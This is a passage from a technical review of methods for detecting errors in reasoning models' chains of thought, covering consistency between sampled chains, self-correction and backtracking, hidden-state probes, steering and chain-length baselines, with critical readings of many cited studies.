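In one example, the question is which city is home to the multinational company that Robert Smith founded. The model answers New York City in three of four attempts, but names a different company each time. Because the answers mostly agree, only comparing the chains reveals that the model is guessing.

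The table gives average results for five reasoning models on HotpotQA. All four scores together had an AUROC of 0.79.

| Score | AUROC alone | Loss in AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between chains | 0.77 | 0.026 |
| Answer uncertainty | 0.76 | 0.009 |
| Fit of reasoning to answers | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| Coherence within the chain | 0.55 | 0.003 |

Coherence within the chain is the only one of the four scores that can be measured without further attempts at the question, but it adds almost nothing to the other three. Leaving it out lowered performance by between 0.001 and 0.004 on each model. For one model, consistency between chains did slightly better alone than all four scores combined.

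The coherence score, however, measures how much the model wrote about people, places and other entities that it didn't use in the end, not whether its steps contradict each other. The equal weights may also understate its value. When Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on part of the data, coherence received between 6% and 28% of the total. But the coherence score's AUROC on its own, 0.55, doesn't depend on the weights and is close to chance.

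Measuring consistency between chains may work partly because it picks up differences in their final answers. The condensing model is given each chain's final answer and keeps the steps that lead to it, so two condensed chains with different answers will often contradict each other. Without condensing, the comparison between chains had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.66 on HotpotQA. This lower score may instead be because long, exploratory chains contain too much irrelevant text for the NLI model.

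#### Older methods on reasoning models

In the same experiments, semantic entropy, an earlier method, had an AUROC of 0.77 on HotpotQA for step-by-step answers from Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model, but only 0.52 to 0.56 for six reasoning models. SINdex, which like semantic entropy compares only final answers, scored 0.74 to 0.78 on reasoning models, so the results don't support Wang and colleagues' broad claim that methods limited to final answers fail on these models.

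The token probabilities are a more likely cause. A reasoning model's answer is usually fixed by the end of its chain, and the model may then give the answer's tokens probabilities near 1, whether or not the answer is right. The average entropy of the answer's tokens did similarly badly on the same six models, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.62.

### Asking about one step again

Repetition can also test a single step. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that a model gets wrong in the middle of a chain but right when someone asks about them separately. They ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 2,500 questions from a dataset that they also use for mathematics training, and a larger Qwen model acted as judge:

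1. The judge decides whether the final answer is right.
2. If it is wrong, the judge finds the faulty step and classifies the error as a conflict with the context or a factual error.
3. For a factual error, the judge rewrites the fact as a question that makes sense alone.
4. The original model answers this question without the chain. A right answer means that it knew the fact, and a wrong one indicates a gap in its knowledge.

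They repeated the classification with a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

| Outcome | Qwen judge | GPT-OSS judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Factual error, although the model knew the fact | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Factual error from a knowledge gap | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Conflict with the context | 7.1% | 10.2% |

Errors on known facts therefore make up about 68% of wrong answers according to one judge and 59% according to the other. Hu and colleagues call these errors "context-sensitive" and conclude that the surrounding reasoning misled the model.

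The procedure can't establish that the context was responsible. Suppose a model gets a certain fact right 80% of the time, regardless of context. If it gets the fact wrong in a chain and is asked again, it will be right 80% of the time. The procedure would label most of these errors context-sensitive, although the context made no difference. A control would be to have the model rewrite the faulty step several times with the original chain still in place. If it usually got the fact right there too, the original error was due to chance in sampling.

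A second experiment provides better evidence for the effect of context. Hu and colleagues added irrelevant conditions to mathematics problems, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.7% to 75.1% for the same model and from 94.8% to 81.5% for its reasoning version. Some additions may have accidentally changed the problems, but drops this large suggest that extra text does mislead these models.

Hu and colleagues also used repeated chains to train the model. The model wrote eight chains for each question and judged whether each step agreed with the other seven chains. Training rewarded steps that agreed, and agreement with a chain that reached the right answer counted for more. After training, errors on known facts fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all questions. Conflicts with the context, the category closest to contradiction between steps, rose from 7.1% to 7.7%. That rise is only about 14 questions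 and could be noise, but there is no sign that training for agreement between chains reduced contradiction within them. The published breakdown compares the trained model only with the original, so ordinary reinforcement learning might account for some of the improvement.

### Defining hallucination as variance

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) uses the word "hallucination" only for answers that change when someone rewords the question, so the claim in its title is true by definition. It attributes wrong answers that stay the same to bias or missing knowledge.

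The claim that most wrong answers are unstable could turn out to be false. Testing it requires knowing which answers are wrong, but the paper's tables report only stability, not accuracy.

To measure stability, Flouro and Chadwick write k versions of a question, have the model answer each at temperature 0, and calculate the share of answers that match the most common one. If six of ten versions of the apple problem produce "22", the stability is 0.6. This measures the effect of wording rather than of random sampling, although temperature 0 doesn't remove all other variation.

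Their main result is that stability rose from 23.8% to 55.9% when they removed 32% of the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Their company is developing the compression method and has a patent pending. The results on two named sets of 50 questions are much less favourable:

| Questions | Original model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.296 | 0.316 |
| Factual questions | 0.440 | 0.232 |

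Both figures for the compressed model are far below 55.9%, so the main result must come from other questions. Flouro and Chadwick attribute the fall on factual questions to a collapse onto "stable but wrong answers", but a lower score means the answers became less stable.

In one of the paper's examples, the original model gave several answers when asked in different ways for the largest planet, including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. The compressed model answered six times that the largest planet is the sun. By the paper's definition, the compressed model hallucinates less on this question, although its answer was wrong.

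### How much scores change from run to run

*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) measures instability without equating it with hallucination. It proposes G-Pass@k, which counts a question as solved only if at least a set share of k attempts are right. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time gets five out of five attempts right only about 33% of the time, a difference that its average score doesn't show.

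In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured this variation on a larger scale. They tested ten prompting strategies with GPT-4.1 Nano and twelve models with a single prompting setup, running each combination 30 times on six tasks. On HotpotQA, the best strategy beat the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs, so a single comparison would often have ranked them the wrong way round. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7.

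Self-consistency voting had the highest run-to-run noise of the ten strategies, at 8.1 on the study's scale compared with 2.7 for a single chain. Its average score was also lower, at 0.23 compared with 0.28. The noise is surprising because combining several answers should reduce it. The tasks may partly explain this, since they include writing sonnets and computer code, and a vote can't pick a winner if no two outputs match exactly.

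Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance of scores on individual questions among several sources, much as in the law of total variance. About a quarter remained after accounting for the task, the system, the question and other known factors. Most of this remainder, which they call unexplained, is probably ordinary variation between attempts, because the terms for system and question capture only how well each system does on each question on average. A separate term for repeated runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance, but it covers only shifts that affect a whole run.

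Variation between chains also affects tests of drift scores. If a model gets a question right on only some attempts, chance partly determines whether a given chain counts as wrong. An AUROC based on one chain per question would therefore change if the researchers ran the model again.

### Reasoning length and the share of error due to variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether models fail consistently or erratically. They divide the error on each question into two parts:

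error = bias² + variance.

Bias² measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. They call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". One of their versions uses the Brier score, which treats each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences from the right list. For the apple problem, it gives these values:

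| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 22, 23 and 24 equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 23 in 80%, 22 in 20% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |

A high share doesn't mean a model is unreliable. When there is only one wrong alternative, the share equals the accuracy, so the last model has both the highest share and the fewest errors.

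Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025. They grouped questions by average reasoning length and found a higher variance share in the groups with longer reasoning. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about the model's own safety-related preferences.

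Part of this trend could come from mistakes in the answer keys, because the method assumes there are none. A model that always gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key appears to have pure bias. Such cases would most affect the results on easy questions, where other errors are rare and the reasoning is short.

Their second comparison avoids this problem. For each question, they split the attempts at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had a much higher variance share, although accuracy was similar in the two groups. Some of the variation on the science questions comes from the prompts, which used ten different sets of worked examples. But unless the examples also affected length, they would add about as much variation to both groups.

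A long chain is therefore a sign that other attempts at the same question would disagree with it. It is a much weaker sign that the chain is wrong, because the longer chains were right nearly as often as the shorter ones.

Larger reasoning budgets, however, slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. In *ReasonBENCH*, higher effort settings made no reliable difference to run-to-run variance. Perhaps models write more when they are already undecided, in which case longer chains would result from the disagreement rather than cause it.

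Hägele and colleagues also tested whether models disagree more between attempts at a question when their chains use the word "Wait" more often, since it often introduces a second thought. The variance share rose with the frequency of "Wait" on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but showed no clear relation to it on the GPQA science questions.

### Errors repeated in every sample

All methods based on repeated chains miss errors that the model makes every time. If the model always calculates a quarter of 48 as 14, voting returns 22, semantic entropy is 0 and RACE finds no conflict between chains. Within-chain variance can miss such errors too, as it does in chain B.

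Hägele and colleagues generated 320 answers per GPQA question with o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but the bias stayed the same.

With few samples, a model can appear to make the same error every time when it doesn't. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all five of five attempts will produce it 59% of the time, and all ten of ten attempts will produce it 35% of the time.

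Each further attempt also takes about as much computation as the original answer. RACE uses five, so for a chain of 10,000 tokens it would generate about 50,000 more. The added delay can be proportionally much smaller, because a graphics chip can generate several chains at once. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, RACE took 46 seconds per question, compared with 31 seconds for the main answer alone.

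Consistent errors made up a larger share of all errors on questions that the models answered after little reasoning, so repeated sampling is likely to miss more of the errors there. The results suggest that it is most worthwhile on questions that produce long chains, where it should reveal more of the errors, although these chains also take the most compute to repeat.

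## Self-correction: when an inconsistency is a repair

Reasoning models write long chains partly because they test ideas, withdraw them and start again. A later step can contradict an earlier one by correcting it, as when step 3 of chain C replaces the 38 apples with "No, 48 − 12 = 36 remain." A measure that compares all pairs of steps counts such a correction against the chain.

### Testing only the claims still in force

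A measure can avoid this by keeping a list of live claims, meaning claims that the chain has stated and not withdrawn. A program or a judge model reads the chain in order. When a step retracts a claim, the program takes it off the list, adds the replacement, and checks only the live claims for contradictions. For chain C, the list develops like this:

| Step | Change | Live claims afterwards |
|---|---|---|
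| 1 | Add sold = 12 | sold = 12 |
| 2 | Add left = 38 | sold = 12, left = 38 |
| 3 | Remove left = 38, add left = 36 | sold = 12, left = 36 |
| 4 | Add total = 46 | sold = 12, left = 36, total = 46 |
| 5 | Add bags = 23 | sold = 12, left = 36, total = 46, bags = 23 |

The 38 and the 36 are never on the list together, so chain C contains no live contradiction. In chain A, nothing retracts the 36 before step 3 uses 38, so both are live and the conflict counts.

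When the model retracts a claim, the program also has to remove whatever the model derived from it. If chain C had continued to "38 + 10 = 48 apples" before the correction, removing only the 38 would leave a total of 48 on the list, which would conflict with the later 46. The program must therefore track which claims each step relies on. Mukherjee and colleagues ask a model to identify these claims.

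Deciding what counts as a retraction is harder. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models in abductive reasoning, has a rubric for counting backtracks that could serve here. It includes admitting an error, restarting, changing strategy and noticing a missed detail, but not comparing two valid approaches or using a "however" that admits no error. The "No" in chain C would qualify. If step 3 had read only "48 − 12 = 36 remain", it would not qualify as a retraction under the rubric, and a harmless correction would be counted as a contradiction. Always letting the newest claim replace the older one would fix this, but it would also excuse chain A, where 38 replaces 36 without comment. Telling an unannounced correction from an unannounced error requires checking the arithmetic.

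Retractions can also be wrong. A model that writes "36 remain" and then "No, 38 remain" has a consistent list of live claims and a wrong answer. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) therefore grades backtracks by where they lead:

- A valid backtrack returns to some earlier step.
- A correct one abandons a wrong step for a right one.
- A perfect one also returns to the last right step before the error, so it discards no good work.

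The correction in chain C is perfect because it drops step 2 and continues from step 1. But assigning these grades requires knowing which steps are right, so they are useful for evaluating how a model tends to correct itself, but not for checking a new chain.

### Separate scores for the step and the chain so far

Hidden states offer another way to ask whether a chain is currently on track. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, train two probes that give a score after every sentence:

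- The step score estimates the probability that the current sentence introduces wrong or unsupported information.
- The prefix score estimates the probability that the whole chain up to that point is in a "hallucinated state".

In chain C, an ideal step score would be high only at step 2. An ideal prefix score would also rise at step 2, then fall at step 3, when the chain corrects the error. In chain B, the ideal prefix score would rise at step 1 and stay high.

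#### How the labels were made

Lu and colleagues collected about 8,200 usable chains, containing about 202,000 sentences, from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first judged whether each final answer was correct. Given that verdict, it then labelled every step and every prefix. If the answer was incorrect, it had to identify the point where the chain went wrong.

Lu and colleagues discarded chains whose last prefix label did not match the answer. They also discarded chains with implausible transitions, such as a recovery on a wrong step after five or more contaminated ones. Experts reviewed 5% of the remaining chains and agreed with over 96% of the labels.

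Under these rules, a chain counts as having recovered from its errors by the end if and only if its final answer is right. One of Lu and colleagues' own examples, a puzzle about five golfers, shows the problem with this. The model contradicts itself repeatedly and then answers that Mya finished second-to-last. This is wrong according to the answer key, so the last prefix is labeled as hallucinated. But the puzzle, as printed, states that Mya finished second-to-last. With a correct key, the last prefix would have been labeled as not hallucinated, despite the same contradictions in the chain.

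#### How well the scores work

The step probe reads a weighted average of the hidden states in the current sentence, with the last token weighted about 2.7 times as much as the first. The prefix probe receives the same average and the step score, but has no memory of its earlier outputs, so it depends on the hidden states to carry information forward. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Chains with wrong answers | Step score | Prefix score, all steps | Prefix score, last step |
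|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 48% | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The last column measures how well the finished chain's score predicts a wrong answer. For the first two models, the figures for all steps may be higher partly because contamination becomes more common as chains go on. For Llama, 59% of all prefixes are contaminated, compared with 73% of final ones, so a score that simply rose along every chain would do better than chance across all steps. Position can't help in this way in the last column, which uses only each chain's final score.

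Lu and colleagues report that the method correctly classifies 78% of chains as they unfold. That matches the Llama result at the last step, where labeling every chain as wrong would already be correct about 73% of the time. The improvement over always choosing the more common outcome is much larger for the DeepSeek model, from about 52% to 88%.

Streaming detection is also less reliable early in a chain. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the step probe caught only about a third of the wrong steps in the first third of Llama's chains, compared with more than 80% in the last third.

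#### Whether the prefix score can recover

The prefix score can fall again, but tends to do so slowly. In one chain, it returned to a low level only after several correct steps in a row. Lu and colleagues conclude that a hallucinated state builds up quickly and fades slowly.

The training method may cause some of this asymmetry. One part of the training penalizes the prefix probe by

[max(0, step score − prefix score)]² × (step score)².

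The penalty is 0.29 when the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.3, but zero when the step score is 0.1 and the prefix score is 0.7. This term therefore pushes the prefix score up after a bad step but never down after a good one, so the model learns to lower it only from the prefix labels.

The main example of recovery is a question about when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. The model identifies Descartes, then digresses into a confused discussion of his birthplace that includes an invented city, before returning to the dates and answering correctly. The prefix score rises from 0.22 to 0.88 during the digression and then falls only to 0.71, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected a correct answer.

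The model also never withdraws the invented city. It stops discussing the birthplace, which the answer doesn't depend on. A list of live claims would still contain the false statement, so the list would need to record which claims the answer depends on as well as which ones the model has retracted.

### Drift as being stuck

In *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues study chains that fail to recover. They analysed thousands of reasoning paths, using "drift" to mean a model getting locked into a flawed pattern. Their abstract reports some tendencies common to all the models and others specific to each.

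A third-party summary on the website Papernotes gives more detail. The data contain 100 rollouts for each step of a chain, each labelled as a success or failure. A classifier assigned each step one of eight functions, such as problem setup, planning, computation, self-checking or managing uncertainty. The researchers then counted how often each function followed each of the others in successful and failed paths.

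Rollouts from early in a chain reached a different outcome from the original chain more than 47% of the time, and later rollouts did so much less often, which the summary calls a funnel effect. If a model solves a problem half the time, two independent attempts would disagree 50% of the time, so early rollouts behave almost like fresh attempts. Any model should show some drop in disagreement, because later rollouts share more text with the original.

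Failed paths in both models tended to skip the problem setup and go straight to planning, and to avoid steps that manage uncertainty. The models also had their own patterns:

- Llama showed "inertial drift", repeating the same function from step to step.
- Qwen showed "chaotic drift", jumping between functions and often returning to earlier ones.

Inertial drift is nearly the opposite of what a variance score measures. A chain that repeats the same kind of step probably has similar scores throughout. If so, a user who treats high variance as a warning might catch some of Qwen's failures but miss Llama's.

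#### What activation steering changed

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct drift while the model was writing, by adding a vector to its hidden states. According to Papernotes, they built up to 72 such vectors, one for each pair of a current and a next function. Each is the average difference between the hidden states of steps that led to success and steps that led to failure. At every token, the method checks whether the hidden state is closer to the average for healthy transitions or for unhealthy ones. It adds a correction only in the second case. The summary gives these accuracies:

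| Model | Steering | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | No | 82.5% | 35.0% | 25.6% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | Yes | 87.6% | 55.6% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 14B | No | 93.7% | 54.4% | 26.7% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 14B | Yes | 95.6% | 62.5% | 36.7% | 57.6% |

The largest gain, 20.6 points on AIME 2024, amounts to about six of the 30 questions. Steering also made the models set up the problem more often and plan less hastily, which fits the diagnosis. But the vectors could carry any difference between successful and failed steps, not just the difference in function. Vectors with either the current or the next function chosen at random still did slightly better than no steering, so part of the benefit seems to come from a general push towards success. Randomizing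 both functions badly damaged the reasoning.

### Whether backtracking predicts a right answer

Steering made the models more likely to enter steps where they manage uncertainty, and accuracy rose. But most studies of backtracking find that chains with more of it are wrong more often.

In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 chains from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its thinking mode off, scored every line for how strongly it reversed earlier work. The table covers lines that scored at least 50 or 60. A burst is two or more such lines, each within 500 words of the next.

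| | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, right | AIME 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains with a backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% | 81–84% | 98% |
| Median position of the first one | word 2,500 | word 3,500 | word 2,100 | word 3,500 |
| Bursts per chain | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 | 1.3–1.4 | 3.3–3.4 |
| Backtracks per 100 lines in the last twentieth | 1.6–1.7 | 9.5–9.9 | 1.0–1.2 | 5.0–5.3 |

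Most correct chains contain a backtrack, so a single backtrack is weak evidence that a chain is wrong. Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs are often healthy and that late clusters of repairs are a bad sign. They found the same pattern in 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

However, these averages pool all the problems. Hard problems produce most of the wrong chains and probably more backtracking, so difficulty could explain some of the gap. The late difference could also arise because a model that has found an answer usually spends the end of its chain writing it up, which leaves little to reverse.

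The evidence that wrong chains cluster their backtracks more is weaker than the evidence that they backtrack more often. If backtracks occurred at random, about 63% would fall into bursts at an average of one per 1,000 words, and about 86% would at two per 1,000. Wrong chains could therefore have a larger share of their backtracks in bursts just because they backtrack more often.

A much larger study had less favorable results for self-correction. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million chains from small Qwen and Llama models during training for changes of strategy. GPT-4o detected such shifts in only 6.3% of chains, and they usually went with lower accuracy. The rate is low partly because the study used a stricter definition, which counted changes of approach but not local corrections. In addition, about 31% of the chains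 came from the smallest model's attempts at sliding-block puzzles that it almost never solved, so a shift had little chance to help.

Reconsidering can help when it is prompted, even though spontaneous shifts had little success. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked the models again with a cue such as "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points. They found that the cue worked reliably when the model's entropy had been high.

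Human annotations in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) similarly showed that models often reflected on their work, but that only a small share of these reflections were effective.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model that reasons in hidden states without writing steps. On multiple-choice questions, it counted a backtrack when the model's leading answer held for at least three internal steps and was then replaced by another that also held. The model backtracked on 32% of questions, and its accuracy was 34% higher on those than on the others, but only 52% of the backtracks ended on the right answer. The paper attributes the higher accuracy to revision, although the comparison is between different questions.

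### Comparing chains for the same question

The best way to control for difficulty is to compare several chains for the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten reasoning models, 300 competition mathematics questions and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The team sampled 16 chains per question and subtracted each question's average from the measurements of its chains. This removes correlations that arise only because harder questions lead to longer and less accurate chains.

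One study measured the share of each chain that a language model classified as review, meaning text that checks, restates or undoes earlier work without making progress. For most models, chains with more review tended to be less accurate than other chains for the same question, so differences in question difficulty don't explain the link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where more review went with higher accuracy. Some of the DeepSeek models also did better with more review on easier mathematics questions. The relation therefore depends on the model, and it is clearest on hard problems.

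#### Failed-step fraction

Feng, Kempe and colleagues found a more consistent predictor in the failed-step fraction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each chain into a graph of steps and marked the ones on branches that the model had tried and abandoned. The measure is

failed-step fraction = abandoned steps / all steps.

A "failed" step here is one that was abandoned, whether or not it was incorrect. Chains A and B contain no abandoned steps, so they score 0 despite their wrong answers, while chain C has one abandoned step out of five and scores 0.2. The AUROC on the four apple chains is only 0.25. In the study's much longer chains, however, a lower fraction of failed steps was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models on both sets of questions. Abandoned claims can therefore help predict whether an answer is correct, even though it is right to leave them off a live-claim list.

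The correlations were statistically significant, but with up to 4,800 mathematics chains per model, even a correlation of 0.03 could be. A selection test gives a better idea of their practical value. Picking the chain with the lowest fraction from 64 per AIME 2025 question raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. The test doesn't include a majority vote over the same 64 answers. Choosing among finished chains shows only that the fraction predicts which ones are right, although Feng, Kempe and colleagues call the result causal evidence.

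They also found almost no correlation between correctness and how early the first failed step came. This casts some doubt on the idea that early backtracks are healthier, and on Chen and colleagues' similar claim about early instability peaks. The timing differences in pooled data may arise because easier questions have shorter chains, in which everything happens sooner.

#### Removing the failed branch

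To test whether abandoned branches do harm, Feng, Kempe and colleagues edited 240 chains that had reached wrong answers. They cut each chain off after a failed branch, then kept the branch, deleted it or replaced it with a short summary. The model continued each version eight times. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

| Model | Branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
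| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch helped every time. But the experiment used only chains that had reached wrong answers, which would produce a gain even if such branches were harmless on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success before it takes one of two equally likely branches, which change that chance to 80% or 20%. Of the chains that reach wrong answers, 80% took the worse branch. If the model continues these chains from just after the branch, it succeeds 32% of the time, compared with 50% from just before it. Deleting the branch therefore appears to add 18 points, even though branching doesn't change the average success rate. Making the same edits to chains that reached correct answers would show how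 much of the gain comes from this selection.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that abandoned work does harm. It reports that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20% across 11 models and 8 reasoning tasks. New attempts tended to repeat errors with a similar structure, and in some models repeated self-refinement made the answers worse. A retracted claim can therefore still influence the next step, because its text remains in the model's context.

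## Whether drift signals add anything to trace length, difficulty and simple baselines

Hard questions tend to produce long, uncertain chains that end in wrong answers. A drift score can therefore predict wrong answers just by being higher on hard questions, even if it doesn't distinguish chains that drifted from chains that didn't.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right but only 30 of 100 hard ones. Suppose also a score is high on every hard question and low on every easy one. The score is high for 70 of the 80 wrong chains and 30 of the 120 right ones, so its AUROC for detecting wrong chains is 0.81. But it does no better than chance at telling a right chain from a wrong one for the same question.

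Such a score can still help a user decide which answers to doubt. But it measures the question rather than the reasoning, so a prediction made from the question alone might work just as well. To show that a score measures drift, researchers need to test whether it improves predictions already based on difficulty, chain length and other simple features.

### Chain length as a baseline

The baseline that takes the least computation is the number of tokens in the chain. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic et al., 2025) found that length helps predict whether a reasoning model is right, even after adjusting for problem difficulty and for a length bias that GRPO, a common training method, introduces. Length did about as well as the confidence that models state in words, and the paper describes the two signals as complementary. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors,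 and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives the AUROCs from Devic et al. as 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models.

Comparisons within a question also suggest that length reflects more than difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten chains for each of 150 mathematics problems from two distilled DeepSeek models, then compared right and wrong chains within each problem that had both. Wrong chains were on average 5,541 tokens longer for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger one. Some of this gap may come from chains that repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. When Feng, Kempe and colleagues split the chains for each question into a shorter and a longer half, the shorter half was more accurate at every level of difficulty. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), models stated lower confidence after longer chains, most clearly DeepSeek-R1,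 so length and stated confidence may partly reflect the same uncertainty.

Trace length is a better warning sign for some tasks and models than for others. It reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one of Althoubi's benchmarks, but its strongest result came from a model without reasoning training. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), longer chains did slightly better for most models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an F1 of 0.50 on its shortest quarter of chains and 0.58 on its longest quarter. The correlations were small and were significant for only two models, but a user who treated length as a warning on this task would have distrusted the better answers.

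### Confidence scores that mostly measure length

DeepConf, a method for choosing among chains, scores each chain by its lowest average token confidence over any window of 2,048 tokens. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this score on a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 16 chains for each of 200 MATH-500 and 300 GSM8K problems. The AUROCs below compare only chains for the same problem, which removes the effect of difficulty.

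| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chain length (shorter is better) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

For the last row, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the chain's length, then ranked the chains by the difference between their actual and predicted scores. This ranking was indistinguishable from chance. On MATH-500, only 31 problems had both right and wrong answers, and the 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.61, so a modest signal is still possible there.

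The score depends on length because a longer chain has more chances to reach a low value. If each token's confidence were independent of the others, averaging 2,048 values would shrink the fluctuations by a factor of about 45, and the lowest average would barely depend on length. But confidence changes slowly along a chain, and averaging removes little of a slow change. Mallappa found that within single long MATH-500 chains, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the scored part grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, but by only 0.15 when the tokens' values were shuffled.

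Any score that takes an extreme value over a chain, including the maximum instability, the largest jump and the worst fall, could have this problem. Grünefeld and colleagues avoid extremes, and their profiles reached an AUROC of 0.807, well above Mallappa's 0.636 for length on GSM8K. But the Grünefeld comparison includes chains for different problems, so difficulty may account for some of the difference.

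Mallappa found one signal that length doesn't fully explain. Confidence fluctuates more from token to token in wrong chains. After controlling for length, this fluctuation had AUROCs of 0.554 and 0.549, too weak to improve a majority vote.

Controlling for both length and the question can also change which features of the text look useful. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) fitted regressions with both controls on two tasks. Wrong chains used more hedging words on one task but showed no clear difference on the other. Their vocabulary was more varied on one task and less varied on the other. The density of self-corrections didn't differ clearly between right and wrong chains on either task, which suggests length and difficulty explain part of the link between backtracking and wrong answers.

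### Sorting wrong chains with rollouts

A wrong answer can come from a problem too hard for the model, from bad luck, or from one bad step that ruins a promising chain. Only the last clearly involves drift. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) separated the three cases for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They collected 144,000 chains per model on 35,854 hard mathematics problems and merged short paragraphs until every step had at least 400 tokens.

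For each wrong chain, they sampled 8 or 16 rollouts from the start, from the first two steps and from every second step after that. For each point, they took the highest success rate found there or later. They considered the chain unrecoverable once this value was 10% or less.

| Type of failure | Where rollouts can still succeed | Share of wrong chains, 4B and 8B | Missed by the probe, 4B and 8B |
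|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Nowhere, even from the start | 56%, 53% | 72%, 80% |
| Lost at one step | Up to a certain step, but not after it | 39%, 38% | 71%, 81% |
| Near miss | Right to the end | 5%, 9% | 49%, 47% |

Chain A of the apple problem would count as lost at step 3 if most continuations from step 2 reached 23 but almost none did once the 38 was in the sum.

The labels depend on the token limit for rollouts. Each rollout stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the original chains could run to about 16,000. A problem that needs a longer solution could therefore be labeled a capability gap even if the model can solve it.

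#### Predicting a wrong answer

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states from two layers to predict whether the final answer was right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. For comparison, they trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, where the final answer appears and how long the sentences are. This classifier reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B.

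The team had decided in advance that a probe would need to beat the best baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. The gain was about 0.036. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by about the same amount, so the hidden states contain a little extra information. When the team removed the effects of length, difficulty, problem source and two properties of the answer, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model, so its predictions don't come only from length and difficulty.

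The miss rates in the table use a cutoff of 0.5, so the probe misses a wrong chain whenever it gives the answer at least a 50% chance of being right. Across all three types, the 8B probe missed about 78% of wrong chains. This is not very surprising, because only about 17% of the 8B model's chains were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe should rarely give an answer less than a 50% chance of being right. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also flag more correct chains.

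With controls for length, difficulty and similar variables, the 8B probe was 12.5 percentage points more likely to fail to detect a chain lost at one step than a near miss. For the 4B model, the difference was 3.7 points. One possible reason is that the model continues as confidently after a single bad step as it does in a correct chain, which is the problem with chain B.

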